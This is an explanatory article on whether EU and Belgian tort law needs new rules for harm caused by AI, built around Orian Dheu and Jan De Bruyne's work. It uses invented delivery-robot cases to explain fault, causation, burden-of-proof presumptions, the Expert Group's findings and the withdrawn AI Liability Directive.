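# Orian Dheu on whether AI requires new or adapted tort liability rules

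## What have Dheu and De Bruyne argued, and what must a victim prove today?

Tort law, also called extra-contractual liability, determines when one person must compensate another for harm that no contract between them covers. A pedestrian run over by a driver has a claim in tort. If the car drives itself, it is less clear whom the pedestrian should sue and what she would have to prove. European lawmakers and legal scholars have argued since about 2017 over whether the existing rules can handle such cases. Orian Dheu has written on the question since 2019, most often with Jan De Bruyne, now professor of IT law at KU Leuven in Belgium and head of its Centre for IT & IP Law. Their most general claim is that no single decision will settle the question, because anyone who proposes to ease the victim's burden of proof, or to make someone pay without fault, must then make several further choices.

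Before turning to AI liability, Dheu studied air law at Aix-Marseille and worked for almost three years at the French civil aviation administration, according to his biography at ETN-SAS, an EU-funded training network on safer autonomous systems. He joined the Leuven centre in February 2019 for a doctoral project on self-driving vehicles that ran until September 2023. The researchportal.be entry *Orian Dheu* lists eight publications from those years, four of them written with De Bruyne.

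### What the victim has to prove

Suppose a café delivers orders with a small robot. The robot runs into a passer-by on the pavement and she breaks her wrist. She has no contract with the café or with anyone who built the robot, so her claim is in tort.

Ordinarily, she must rely on fault-based liability and prove wrongful conduct, damage, and a causal link between them. The robot has no legal personality and so cannot be at fault itself, which means she must show that a person or company did something wrong. Under rules in force since 1 January 2025, the Belgian Civil Code recognises two forms of fault: breaching a legal rule that commands or forbids specific behaviour, and failing to act as a cautious and reasonable person would have acted in the same circumstances. Carelessness is therefore enough, and in judging it a court may consider whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen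 some damage and how much cost and effort it would have taken to prevent it. If the café ignored the maintenance schedule and let the robot's brakes wear out, she has a good case on fault.

Damage means the losses the law compensates, such as medical bills, missed wages and pain. For a victim with a broken wrist, this is usually the easy part to prove. It is harder for a job applicant rejected by a recruitment program because of her origin, since she has to show what she lost by being rejected.

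A claim that looks strong can still fail on causation. The judge usually asks whether the damage would have happened "but for" the fault, which here means whether the woman's wrist would still have broken if the café had behaved properly. Suppose the robot detected her and tried to stop, but its worn brakes failed. Good brakes would have prevented the accident, so the café's neglect caused the injury. If the software never registered her, however, the robot would not have braked even with good brakes, so the neglect did not cause the injury. She loses against the café, even though it was careless and its robot hit her. She would have to bring a new claim against someone else in the value chain, meaning all those who build, supply, train, update, run or use the system.

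The court may never learn which of the two stories is true. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that decides which party loses if a fact stays unproven. Each party must generally prove what it asserts. If the judge cannot tell whether the software registered the woman, she loses, even though the café or the manufacturer probably has the records that might settle the matter.

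Legislators can shift this risk. Under a reversal of the burden of proof, the defendant must disprove something the victim would normally have to prove, so the café would have to show that it had looked after the brakes. A rebuttable presumption applies only once the victim has established certain facts. The court then takes another fact as true unless the defendant disproves it.

Strict liability goes further because it applies even if the defendant did nothing wrong. Belgian law already applies it to the keeper of an animal and to the parents of a child under 16. If a dog had knocked the woman down, she would not need to show that its keeper was careless, but she would still have to prove her damage and that the dog caused it. Belgian law also makes the keeper of a defective thing strictly liable, which could help her against the café if she could prove that the robot was defective.

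Product liability is a separate claim against the producer. The victim must prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them. Whether the producer was careless does not matter, which is why lawyers often class this as a form of strict liability. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given factors such as its presentation and foreseeable uses. Brakes that wore out because the café neglected them are hardly a defect. Software that cannot recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat may well be one, though somebody has to establish that this is what went wrong. Even then, the producer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

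### Mostly national law

Most tort law in the EU is national, so a victim in Lyon and a victim in Ghent do not have the same claim. Each country has its own definitions of fault and causation and its own rules of evidence. For example, once a fault passes the "but for" test, Belgian courts in principle treat it as a full legal cause, equal to every other necessary cause. Most other countries then apply a second, legal test to decide whether that cause should count. The 2025 reform moved Belgium a little closer to those countries, since a judge may now reject liability where the link is so remote that holding the person liable would be manifestly unreasonable.

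The main harmonised part is product liability, under a directive of 25 July 1985. A directive binds member states to a result, which they then write into their own law. The EU replaced this one in 2024, but the revised directive will cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so people injured by older products will still rely on the 1985 rules. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* that the only other remaining EU instrument is the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems and duties for the companies behind them. The Act does not itself give victims a claim to compensation, but breaching it may count as fault under national law.

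These are the main EU steps of the past decade:

- **February 2017:** European Parliament resolution on civil law rules on robotics.
- **November 2019:** report of the New Technologies Formation of the EU Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (from here on, the Expert Group).
- **February 2020:** European Commission White Paper on AI, with a report on safety and liability.
- **April 2020:** draft report of the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on civil liability for AI.
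- **20 October 2020:** Parliament resolution on the same subject.
- **April 2021:** Commission proposal for the AI Act.
- **28 September 2022:** Commission proposals for an AI Liability Directive and a revised Product Liability Directive.
- **August 2024:** entry into force of the AI Act.
- **October 2024:** adoption of the revised Product Liability Directive.
- **11 February 2025:** Commission announcement on withdrawing the AI Liability Directive.
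- **24 July 2025:** study for the Legal Affairs Committee, Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*.
- **Second half of 2025:** formal withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive.
- **9 December 2026:** deadline for member states to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law.

The chapter *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* calls the European Parliament "a major driver" of activity in the field. The Parliament's October 2020 resolution included the full text of a proposed regulation, almost two years before the Commission published its own proposals.

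Accounts differ slightly on when the AI Liability Directive ended. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says the Commission's work programme of 11 February 2025 revealed that the directive would probably be withdrawn, because no agreement among the member states was foreseeable. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of that year. The common assumption since then is that national law alone governs claims outside product liability. Rimkute (2025) disputes this in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal*, arguing that general principles of EU law still bear on such claims. Even if she is right, a victim still starts with a national code or national case law.

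### The writings, 2019 to 2024

Dheu's first questions were about transport. In *Civil liability challenges for the mobility field* (2019), a poster for his doctoral project, he asked whether manufacturers would be liable for more accidents as the human driver's role shrank, and whether the arrival of new actors would give victims more people to sue. He also asked whether damage would be harder to attribute when components depended on one another technically. A few months later, in ETN-SAS's *Living the life of a legal researcher at KU Leuven's Centre* (2020), he asked who is legally responsible and who pays the victim. He thought the answer was "not an easy one", given the "myriad of actors" involved.

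De Bruyne and Dheu's earliest relevant joint work on liability is a May 2020 blog post, *An EU Perspective on Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, in which they reviewed the Commission's documents and the Parliament's draft report. They welcomed the draft but listed several shortcomings, and they thought more work was needed on whether software can be a "product" and when exactly an AI system is "defective". A product liability claim depends on both, and if software is not a product, someone harmed by stand-alone software has no such claim.

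Dheu and De Bruyne made their most general statement three years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law: A 'Multi-faceted' Reality* (2023), published in the *European Review of Private Law*. They begin with the features of AI that make a harmful decision hard to trace, including opacity (the difficulty of finding out, even afterwards, why a system produced a given output) and autonomy (a system's capacity to act or change its behaviour without a human deciding each step). They argue in the abstract that each policy decision on tort liability for AI "entails several additional choices", so one-layered proposals risk being too simple, or not realistic enough to implement directly. They apply this argument to two test cases, the allocation of the burden of proof and the adoption of strict liability, but do not recommend a regime.

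In the delivery robot example, a legislator who reverses the burden of proof must still decide whether the café has to disprove its fault, the causal link, or both. The legislator must also decide whether the reversal applies from the start or only after the victim has shown something, and whether it covers every AI system or only the dangerous ones. Strict liability requires its own choices. The parliamentary draft of 2020 proposed it for high-risk systems, and the drafters had to specify who would pay, which systems counted as high-risk, what kinds of harm to cover, up to what amount, with which defences, and whether to make insurance compulsory.

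The thesis is true of any reform, since every statute has details, but it becomes interesting where a follow-up choice can undo the main one. If the café must disprove its fault but the woman must still prove causation, the reversal does not help her in the version of the story where nobody can establish what the software registered. A proposal headed "reverse the burden of proof" could therefore leave her where she was or win her the case, depending on whether the reversal also covers causation, which is not clear from the heading. Nobody can sensibly support or oppose such a reform until someone has spelled it out. That is not an argument for leaving the law as it is, and Dheu and De Bruyne take no position on that question in their abstract.

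Dheu's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law*, also dates from 2023. It covers civil liability and insurance for self-driving vehicles under Belgian, French, English and EU law. In the abstract, he expects these vehicles to "highly challenge the current liability setting" and proposes to treat them as parts of a wider "mobility system" rather than as cars with one driver and one maker. He also plans to assess whether the existing frameworks are suitable and possibly make recommendations, but the abstract doesn't include his conclusions or any recommendations.

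In October of that year, De Bruyne and Dheu published the chapter "Liability for damage caused by artificial intelligence – some food for thought and current proposals" in *Tort Liability and Autonomous Systems Accidents* (2023), edited by Phillip Morgan. The publisher writes that tort lawyers "will need to significantly adjust their thinking", but it is describing the whole book, so this is not necessarily De Bruyne and Dheu's own view.

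In *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (2023), De Bruyne, Dheu and their Leuven colleague Charlotte Ducuing welcome the Commission's two proposals of 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased proof in fault-based claims, and the revised Product Liability Directive. Their abstract lists issues they want resolved, including unclear terms, the position of claimants, the uncertain fit with other EU initiatives, and many problems of interpretation around fault. They also raise an objection they call more fundamental. In their view, the Commission had chosen the product liability rules to capture all liability issues with AI systems, thereby "losing the connection to 'product' as a grounding concept". Three years earlier, De Bruyne and Dheu had asked whether software could be a product. The Commission had since answered yes, and the concern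 was now how broadly the term could be applied.

Dheu's latest work on the subject appears to be *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium*, a book chapter he wrote with his doctoral supervisors, Peggy Valcke and Ilse Samoy, and with De Bruyne. In its one-sentence abstract, Dheu, De Bruyne and colleagues (2024) write that without a special regime for self-driving vehicles, victims will have to rely on the existing Belgian legal frameworks.

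## Why is fault hard to establish when AI causes harm, and how far does existing law cope?

Without a special regime, most people harmed by an AI system will have to prove fault. Dheu and De Bruyne begin their 2023 article by explaining that this is hard because the system may be opaque and may act without a human deciding each step. Dheu had also pointed in 2020 to the large number of actors involved. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, is the best guide to how each of these difficulties affects a claim. It goes through the elements of liability one at a time.

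### Where claims break down

Opacity mainly makes causation harder to prove. The Expert Group compares two smoke detectors that fail to sound the alarm. One has bad wiring, which anyone who opens it can see. The other has an error in its firmware, the software built into the device, and finding it requires analysing the code and checking whether it suited the hardware. If the software has also adjusted itself to data it collected in use, the analysis is harder and more expensive. The victim has to decide whether to pay for the analysis before she knows whether she will win, which may deter her from suing.

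How sure a judge must be about what caused the harm depends on the country. Common-law courts require only that the alleged cause be more likely than not, while most civil-law systems traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high degree of probability. A victim who can show a 60 per cent chance that the algorithm caused her injury could recover full damages under the common-law rule but nothing under the stricter one.

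Autonomy makes fault hard to establish at an earlier stage, when the court asks what a careful person would have done. People know how a drill ought to work, so a judge can ask whether the defendant picked the right drill and used it properly. There is often no settled idea of how a system that changes with use ought to work. The victim then has to persuade the court which level of care applied before she can show that the defendant fell short of it. A developer may answer that it used the best knowledge available at launch, and that no design flaw caused the system's later behaviour. She may then be able to challenge only the decision to release the system, or to use it in that place.

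Whether a harm seems foreseeable depends a lot on how the parties describe the risk. Abungu (2026), writing about American negligence law in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe it in general terms and defendants to point to the particular error. It is obvious that a pavement robot might hit somebody, but not that it would mistake a woman in a silver raincoat for a puddle. Abungu argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused developers because the path to the harm was novel, complex or obscure. That seems right, since a developer rarely has to predict the exact mistake to make the robot drive more slowly.

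*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* is more pessimistic. It argues that AI makes errors so unusual that they leave a "foreseeability gap" in tort law. It proposes making liability depend on the reason for the failure, which would require developers to track the provenance of their workflows. Good records would help, but a victim who has to establish the reason for the failure still faces the problem of opacity.

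The length of the value chain makes it hard to know whom to sue, and a victim who sues the wrong party pays for the lawsuit and gets nothing. The Expert Group lists some possible explanations for a self-driving car hitting a tree: poor design, correct data that the car misread, incorrect data from an outside source, a faulty update from the producer or another company, or the owner's failure to install a working one.

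The "but for" test can fail even when every possible wrongdoer is in court. In another of the Expert Group's examples, a surgical robot cuts a patient's artery, either because the surgeon made a mistake or because the robot carried out the surgeon's movements wrongly. The patient can't prove that the injury would have been avoided but for either error, because the other may have caused it. In some countries the patient could therefore end up without a claim, although everyone agrees that one of the two caused the harm. Most European systems avoid this by making all the possible wrongdoers liable for the whole loss, which is hard on those who did not cause it.

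### "At least basic protection"

The Expert Group listed seven features of the new technologies that affect liability: complexity, opacity, openness to outside input, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data, and vulnerability to cyberattack. Each might be a gradual change, but the group thought that together they were disruptive. It still concluded that existing national tort rules gave victims "at least basic protection". The group based this conclusion on a comparison of national laws and on use cases such as self-driving cars, smart homes and drones, and did not count how many victims go uncompensated.

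They worried that the outcome could be unfair or inefficient. The loss may fall on the wrong person. The owner of a self-driving car still decides when to use it and where to go, but if the producer's algorithms choose the route and speed, and the producer also handles maintenance, the producer may be the better person to pay. A victim may also receive less compensation than if a human had hurt her in the same way. Or her claim may be legally sound but too expensive to bring.

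The Expert Group thought the risks too varied for any single solution. It wanted similar rules for comparable risks, with fault-based and strict liability continuing side by side. Dheu and De Bruyne later made a similar criticism of one-layered proposals, but the Expert Group also set out its own choices in 34 findings.

### Stretching the existing rules

Several of those findings merely extend rules that lawyers already know. Operators, the group's word for those who control the risk of a technology and benefit from its operation, should choose a system that suits the task and their own skills, monitor it and maintain it. Producers should design, describe and market their products so that operators can do this, and should keep monitoring them after sale. If a retailer keeps flying its delivery drones during a forecast storm and one falls on a passer-by, the passer-by can establish the retailer's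 fault without examining the drone's software.

Such duties do not help a patient if a surgical robot injures them in a way nobody could have foreseen and the hospital did everything right. If a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake, the hospital might well have to pay under vicarious liability, which makes a principal liable for the conduct of its helpers. The Expert Group wanted this rule to apply equally to the robot.

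However, liability "to the same extent" would vary with national law. Some countries hold the principal liable without further conditions, but in Germany a principal can avoid tort liability by proving that it chose and supervised the helper with care. A German hospital that did everything right might therefore avoid liability too, although the Expert Group says the hospital in its example should be liable "in any case".

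The experts also discussed what counts as misconduct by a machine, but did not settle it. They leaned towards judging machines by the standard for human helpers for as long as humans do better, and after that by comparable technology on the market. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made, it clearly falls short. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, which is a question about the hospital's own care. Liability for a machine's misconduct therefore adds less to liability for fault as machines improve.

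For cases with many possible defendants, the Expert Group proposed the concept of a "commercial and technological unit". Suppose an alarm fails during a burglary in a smart home. The alarm, the home system and the platform it runs on come from different companies, whose contracts cover how the parts work together and are marketed. If the owner can show that one of these parts caused the loss in a way that triggers liability, but not which one, she should be able to claim the full amount from any of the three companies. To decide whether they form a unit, a court would consider joint marketing, technical interdependence, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. The internet provider would normally fall outside the unit, because the equipment works with any connection.

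The group feared that providers might otherwise split their systems into separate components to blur responsibility. It also saw no reason for a victim to bear the risk of how the companies had organised themselves, when a single company could have supplied everything.

### Belgium's new code

Belgium's 2025 reform is a useful test of how much a country can achieve without a special regime for AI. De Rey explains in *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* that Book 6 of the new Civil Code replaced Articles 1382 to 1386 of the old code after more than two hundred years. Dheu's writings on the subject predate Book 6, so nothing that follows about it is his view. The drafters mentioned AI only once in the preparatory documents, in connection with product liability.

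The criteria for care in Article 6.6 include foreseeability, the cost of prevention, the state of technology and scientific knowledge, and good professional practice. Courts already used most of these criteria before the reform. One hospital had to compensate a young patient for burns from an outdated heating pad without a proper thermostat, and a court could plausibly rule the same way against a hospital that runs an outdated diagnostic program.

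Following the AI Act will not necessarily be enough to avoid a finding of fault. Belgian courts expected a demolition contractor to take precautions beyond the conditions in its permit, and railway companies to do more at unguarded crossings than the regulations required.

The foreseeability requirement is met if the defendant could have foreseen some damage, even if not the exact injury or the particular victim. This helps claimants who describe the risk in general terms, as Abungu expects them to. A defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. The victim can reply that anyone who puts a self-adjusting system on the pavement should know that it may develop harmful behaviour.

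The rules on force majeure could help defendants more. Article 6.7 excuses people who could not possibly comply with the rule they broke, unless the impossibility was their own fault. The judge considers whether the event was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but neither is a separate requirement any longer. Someone supervising a self-driving car might rely on this if the car suddenly ran a red light, much as a driver might after an unexpected heart attack. A developer might also try this defence, arguing that its system is a black box. It is unclear whether an unpredictable output amounts to force majeure. If courts decide that it does, the opacity that already makes fault hard for victims to prove will also give defendants an excuse.

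The new code helps victims more on causation. Under the ordinary rule, the woman hit by the café's robot gets nothing if the judge cannot tell whether good brakes would have prevented her wrist injury. Under Article 6.22, if the café was at fault but the accident might have happened anyway, she receives a share of her loss equal to the likelihood that the café's fault caused it. That likelihood can be any percentage, as long as it is more than hypothetical. Belgian courts could already reach the same result by compensating her for the loss of a chance.

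Article 6.23 applies where similar acts by different people exposed the victim to the risk that materialised, each person would be liable for their own act, and nobody can establish which act caused the damage. Each person then pays in proportion to the likelihood that their act was the cause, but anyone who proves that their act did not cause the damage pays nothing.

### Who pays the €100,000?

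In an invented example, a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian, causing her a loss of €100,000. She proves that three firms were at fault. A software supplier released the navigation program without enough testing, the manufacturer fitted a poor sensor, and a mapping company sent the robot outdated data. One of these faults caused the accident, but nobody can find out which. The court puts the likelihoods at 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

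The table compares Article 6.23 with the Expert Group's joint liability. It assumes that the three firms form a commercial and technological unit, that the pedestrian sues the manufacturer for the full amount under joint liability, and that the firms then divide that amount among themselves by the same percentages.

| | Software supplier (50%) | Manufacturer (30%) | Mapping company (20%) | Pedestrian receives |
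|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6.23, all solvent | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| Joint liability, all solvent | €50,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| Article 6.23, supplier insolvent | €0 | €30,000 | €20,000 | €50,000 |
| Joint liability, supplier insolvent | €0 | €80,000 | €20,000 | €100,000 |

If all three firms can pay, the pedestrian is fully compensated under both rules, though she has to collect from all three under Belgium's Article 6.23 and from only one under joint liability. If the supplier is insolvent, she loses half her compensation under Article 6.23. Under joint liability she still receives all of it, but the manufacturer bears €80,000 for an accident it probably did not cause. If she had sued the mapping company instead, it would have borne €70,000 on a 20 per cent likelihood that it caused the accident.

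The Expert Group thought proportional liability fairer overall to everyone involved, but noted that the victim has to collect from each wrongdoer and bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Joint liability seems better where the firms sell their products as a package, because they chose their partners and could have insisted on insurance, while the pedestrian had no say in the arrangement. The case for making one firm pay for another's insolvency is much weaker when the firms have no such connection.

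The example understates the pedestrian's difficulty, because it assumes she has already proved three separate faults, and neither rule helps her do that. A Belgian defendant might also argue that a poor sensor and an outdated map are not "similar" acts. Some of the possible causes may not involve firms at all. In the Expert Group's own delivery robot case, they include a hacker, teenagers who jumped on the robot for fun, and a falling roof tile. The pedestrian would have to show that the cause lay within the unit before she could use joint liability.

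### Is the difficulty overstated?

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks that talk of autonomous black boxes misleads lawmakers. People choose the data, the model and the training method, and the system then calculates an output according to mathematical rules. Under exactly the same conditions, the same input produces the same output. Kim thinks people still have control, but that it is spread over many of them. Tort law already has ways to deal with several possible causes, including proportional liability, and Kim wants lawyers to examine these before they devise new ones.

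This is a good answer to anyone who believes that a machine's autonomy breaks the link between human conduct and harm, but it helps the pedestrian less. A calculation can follow fixed rules and still be impossible to reconstruct at reasonable cost, particularly if the software has changed since the accident and nobody kept the old version. When many people share control, there are also many possible defendants. Kim concedes that such cases are hard to prove, expects advanced AI to make them harder, and wants proper documentation and access to it. One of Kim's technical premises is also dated. Kim could write in 2023 that most machine-learning applications served specific tasks, whereas Abungu discusses agents that carry out a growing range of work with little human oversight.

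In *Locating fault for AI harms*, Fraser and Suzor (2025) suggest a more practical approach, based on system safety theory. They treat a hazard as a set of conditions, including what the system lets people do, where they use it, and how the organisation around it works, and they advise against searching for one abnormal output with one technical cause. For the café's robot, the question would be why the café sent it out after dark, at full speed, with nobody watching, rather than why the software missed a woman in a dark coat.

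That makes it easier to say what was foreseeable and who should have taken care. It can also help with causation, because a court may be able to tell, without learning what the software registered, that a slower robot would not have broken her wrist. But if the café did limit the robot's speed and watch it, she has to look for a fault in the design or the training instead.

In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues worked through three cases, on cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They found that an expert would have considerable technical difficulty proving fault or a defect even under the best conditions for the victim, where the defendant cooperates and hands over the documentation, training data and logs. They concluded that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof. One reason for the difficulty is that these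 systems learn statistical associations, not causes. A vision system may fail in new lighting or against an unfamiliar background, and even a complete log of its actions may not show why.

The cases were hypothetical, and the researchers worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the year the Commission proposed making proof easier. They also agree with Kim on some points, such as that the level of autonomy is a design choice. Their assumption of full cooperation still matters, because if secrecy were the whole problem, courts could order companies to disclose their records and the rest of the law could stay as it is.

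Existing law therefore copes fairly well with carelessness around a system, such as releasing it too quickly or failing to maintain it, but much less well when the only possible fault is in how the model was designed or trained. Even in the easier cases somebody has to pay for the lawsuit, so Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, wants litigants to have more support and know-how. Mozilla (2025) would keep fault as the baseline and share responsibility along the value chain, but would also make proof easier and improve access to evidence.

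## Should the law make fault and causation easier to prove?

Lawmakers can make proof easier by having the court order the defendant to hand over evidence, letting the court presume a fact, or moving the burden of proof to the defendant altogether. Their choice makes a big difference to the woman with the broken wrist.

Disclosure gives her the café's maintenance records and the robot's logs, but she must still prove as much as before. Disclosure is enough if the records show that nobody serviced the brakes, but not if no expert can tell, even from complete logs, why the software failed to detect her. A presumption or a reversal of the burden of proof can help her even then, because the court can decide in her favour without a full explanation.

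| Tool | What she still has to prove | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evidence | Fault, damage and causation | She does, on every point |
| Rebuttable presumption of causation | Fault, damage, and any other facts that trigger the presumption | The café on causation, once she has proved those facts |
| Reversal for fault only | Damage and causation | The café on fault, she on causation |
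| Reversal for fault and causation | Damage, and that the robot was involved | The café |

What the café must prove to avoid liability also matters. Some courts accept prima facie evidence, where the claimant proves part of the causal chain and experience with similar cases supplies the missing link. The Expert Group explains that the defendant can defeat this by proving a genuine possibility that events took another course. Testimony that teenagers were climbing on the robot a minute earlier might be enough. It would not be enough if the burden of proof were fully reversed, because the café would then have to prove that its own neglect did not cause the injury.

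In a 2017 case about the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur, the EU's Court of Justice distinguished between a presumption and a reversal of the burden of proof. The court let French judges keep a far-reaching presumption that a vaccine had caused an illness, but a full reversal would have breached the 1985 Product Liability Directive.

### The Expert Group's exceptions

The Expert Group wanted victims to go on proving what caused their harm, as a general rule (finding 25). A court could then make this easier after weighing six factors (finding 26):

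- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm
- how likely it is that the cause was either the technology or something else within the same party's sphere
- whether the technology had a known defect, even if nobody can show that the defect did the damage
- how far anyone can trace and understand the system's processes afterwards
- how far anyone can get at the system's data and make sense of them
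- how serious the actual and potential harm is

The second factor could decide cases in which no single explanation is convincing. Suppose a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian and, to use invented numbers, the court finds a 40 per cent chance that a missed update caused the accident and a 30 per cent chance that an employee overloaded the robot. Hackers, teenagers and falling roof tiles account for the other 30 per cent. No single cause is more likely than not, but the two for which the retailer is responsible add up to 70 per cent. The retailer would therefore have to prove that neither of them caused the accident. If it couldn't, it would pay for the whole loss, whereas under a proportional rule like Belgium's it would pay 70 per cent.

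Courts have long made fault and causation easier to prove in cases that don't involve AI. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove that the dealer had been careless, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. German law presumes that a grave medical error caused the patient's decline if errors of that kind can cause such a decline. The Expert Group did not choose one of these techniques for the whole EU, because it did not want to interfere with national procedure.

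The group went further on fault. Once the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm, the defendant should have to disprove fault if proving the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim (finding 27). Finding 15 applies the same idea to defects, so a producer would have to show that its product was safe enough. The group's reason was that producers and operators can often prove the relevant facts much more easily than victims.

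That is convincing for fault, since even a café knows whether it read the instructions and serviced the brakes. It is less convincing for causation. The café bought the robot and may understand its software no better than the woman does, so under a reversal it would have to explain something that only the manufacturer could, if anyone can.

The word "disproportionate" also creates a practical problem. The victim has to persuade a judge that proof would be too hard or too expensive, and she may need an expert to do it.

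The findings on logs avoid some of this trouble. The Expert Group says producers should equip technology to log what it does, where logs are typically essential for establishing what happened and the cost is reasonable (finding 20). The logging must respect data protection and trade secrets (finding 21). The group would require logs in self-driving cars but not in a talking doll, because the doll would have to record a child's conversations. If the logs are missing, or the defendant refuses reasonable access to them, the court should presume whatever the victim needed them to prove (finding 22). In one of the group's examples, two self-driving cars exchange signals about which should enter a lane first, and then crash. One owner refuses to disclose her car's data, so the court presumes that her car told the other to go first and then went anyway.

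This exception seems the easiest to defend. A defendant can avoid it by keeping records and handing them over, which gives companies a reason to do both.

Finally, the burden of proof should shift to a company that breaches a safety rule if the harm is of the kind the rule was meant to prevent (finding 24). Suppose hackers get into a home network, and the owner can show that her internet-connected kettle did not meet the legal cybersecurity standard. The kettle's producer would have to prove that the hackers came in through a different device. The group also considered the opposite rule, under which a company that complied would have a presumption in its favour. It rejected this because the technology changes faster than the rules, and companies should react to new threats before a legislator does. The burden would shift only for breaches of rules adopted by lawmakers, not of technical standards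 that industry develops in practice.

### What exactly shifts?

Dheu and De Bruyne argue that each decision on AI liability requires further choices, and their first test case is the burden of proof. The Expert Group's findings can illustrate this argument, although Dheu and De Bruyne do not use them that way.

Under finding 24, breaching a safety rule reverses the burden of proof on causation "and/or" fault "and/or" defect, which leaves the legislator to choose among them. That choice decides the case for the owner of the kettle. She has already shown that the producer broke the rule, so a reversal on fault barely helps her. She cannot prove which device let the hackers in, and only a reversal on causation helps her with that.

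A legislator must also decide who should carry the burden. If the café's robot has no recorder, the presumption in finding 22 applies against the café, even though the producer left the recorder out. The Expert Group would therefore let the operator recover what it had to pay from the producer (finding 23). That protects the café only if the producer is solvent and within reach of a court. A legislator could instead apply the presumption directly to the producer, but then the victim would have to sue a company that may be on another continent.

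Lawmakers also have to choose what triggers the easier rules of proof. One option is a missing log, which is easy to establish. Another is a set of six factors that a judge must weigh against each other. Those are harder to establish, and a lawyer could hardly tell the woman in advance whether she would benefit from them.

### The AI Liability Directive, step by step

The Commission's 2022 proposal relied on rebuttable presumptions. *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022) calls these a "comparatively mild tool", which the Commission preferred to a wholesale reversal of the burden of proof because it wanted to balance the needs of victims and businesses. The directive would not have given anyone a new claim. The woman would still have sued under Belgian fault rules, but parts of her case would have been easier to prove.

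Suppose that the manufacturer's instructions forbid using the robot after dark. The café sends it out one winter evening anyway, and it drives into her without braking. Under the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), her case would have gone like this:

1. She asks for evidence. Under Article 3, a court could order the manufacturer or the café to disclose evidence about the robot if she presented enough to make her claim plausible. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care at issue, unless it proved otherwise.
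2. She establishes fault. Article 4 requires her to prove it under the ordinary rules, unless the court has already presumed it because of the refusal to disclose. Here she points to the instructions and the time of the accident.
3. She shows that the fault could well have mattered. It must be reasonably likely that using the robot in the dark influenced the system's output, or in this case its failure to produce one, namely the command to brake.
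4. She proves that this failure caused her injury. If the café says that she had slipped on ice before the robot reached her, she has to deal with that herself.

The court would then presume that the café's fault led to the robot's failure to brake. The café could rebut that presumption, perhaps by showing that the same software had missed people in similar coats at noon.

Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems, but the presumption in Article 4 could apply to any AI system, according to the text of Article 1 in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. If the robot did not count as high-risk, the woman would have had to rely on national law to obtain evidence. If it did, the café could still have blocked the presumption by showing that she could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link.

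The presumption was also narrower than the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) suggests. Article 4 covers only the link between the fault and the system's output, whereas the *Questions and answers* describes a presumption that the breach "caused the damage". The difference is small for the pavement robot, because the robot visibly injured the woman's wrist. It is larger for a patient whose doctor used a faulty diagnostic program, because the patient would still have to prove that the doctor relied on the program and that a correct diagnosis would have led to a better result.

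Article 4 would not have solved the case of the worn brakes either. The court does not know whether the software detected the woman, and the brakes had no effect on whether it did. Because the café's fault did not affect the software's output, the court could not presume a link between them, and the woman would still have to prove causation.

The proposal was therefore most useful to victims who could show that somebody had misused or neglected the AI system. If the only possible fault lay in the system's design or training, victims would usually have needed evidence disclosed under Article 3 before they could rely on Article 4.

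### Unclear terms and two separate laws

De Bruyne and colleagues, including Dheu, welcomed both of the Commission's proposals but saw many open questions about fault. These questions were important because the claimant had to establish fault before the presumption could apply.

De Bruyne and Wannes Ooms later explained some of these questions in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Smuha. Dheu did not co-write the chapter and may not share its criticism. Under the proposal, fault seemed to mean breaching a "duty of care". Belgian lawyers, however, generally agree that a person can be at fault without breaching a pre-existing duty, and they treat care as a standard for judging conduct. De Bruyne and Ooms also found it unclear whether a claimant would have to show that the defendant could foresee some damage, as Belgian law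 requires for carelessness.

A third doubt was whether the proposal let national law keep a personal condition for fault. Belgian law then required that the defendant had acted freely and could judge the consequences. The new Belgian code no longer mentions this condition, although some scholars think it survives through defences such as force majeure.

These doubts would probably not have changed the result for the woman and the café, because anyone can foresee that a robot might hit somebody if it drives in the dark against its instructions. The objection is stronger as a prediction about the EU as a whole. Courts in different countries would have filled the gaps with their own ideas of fault, so the same evidence could have triggered the presumption in one country but not in another.

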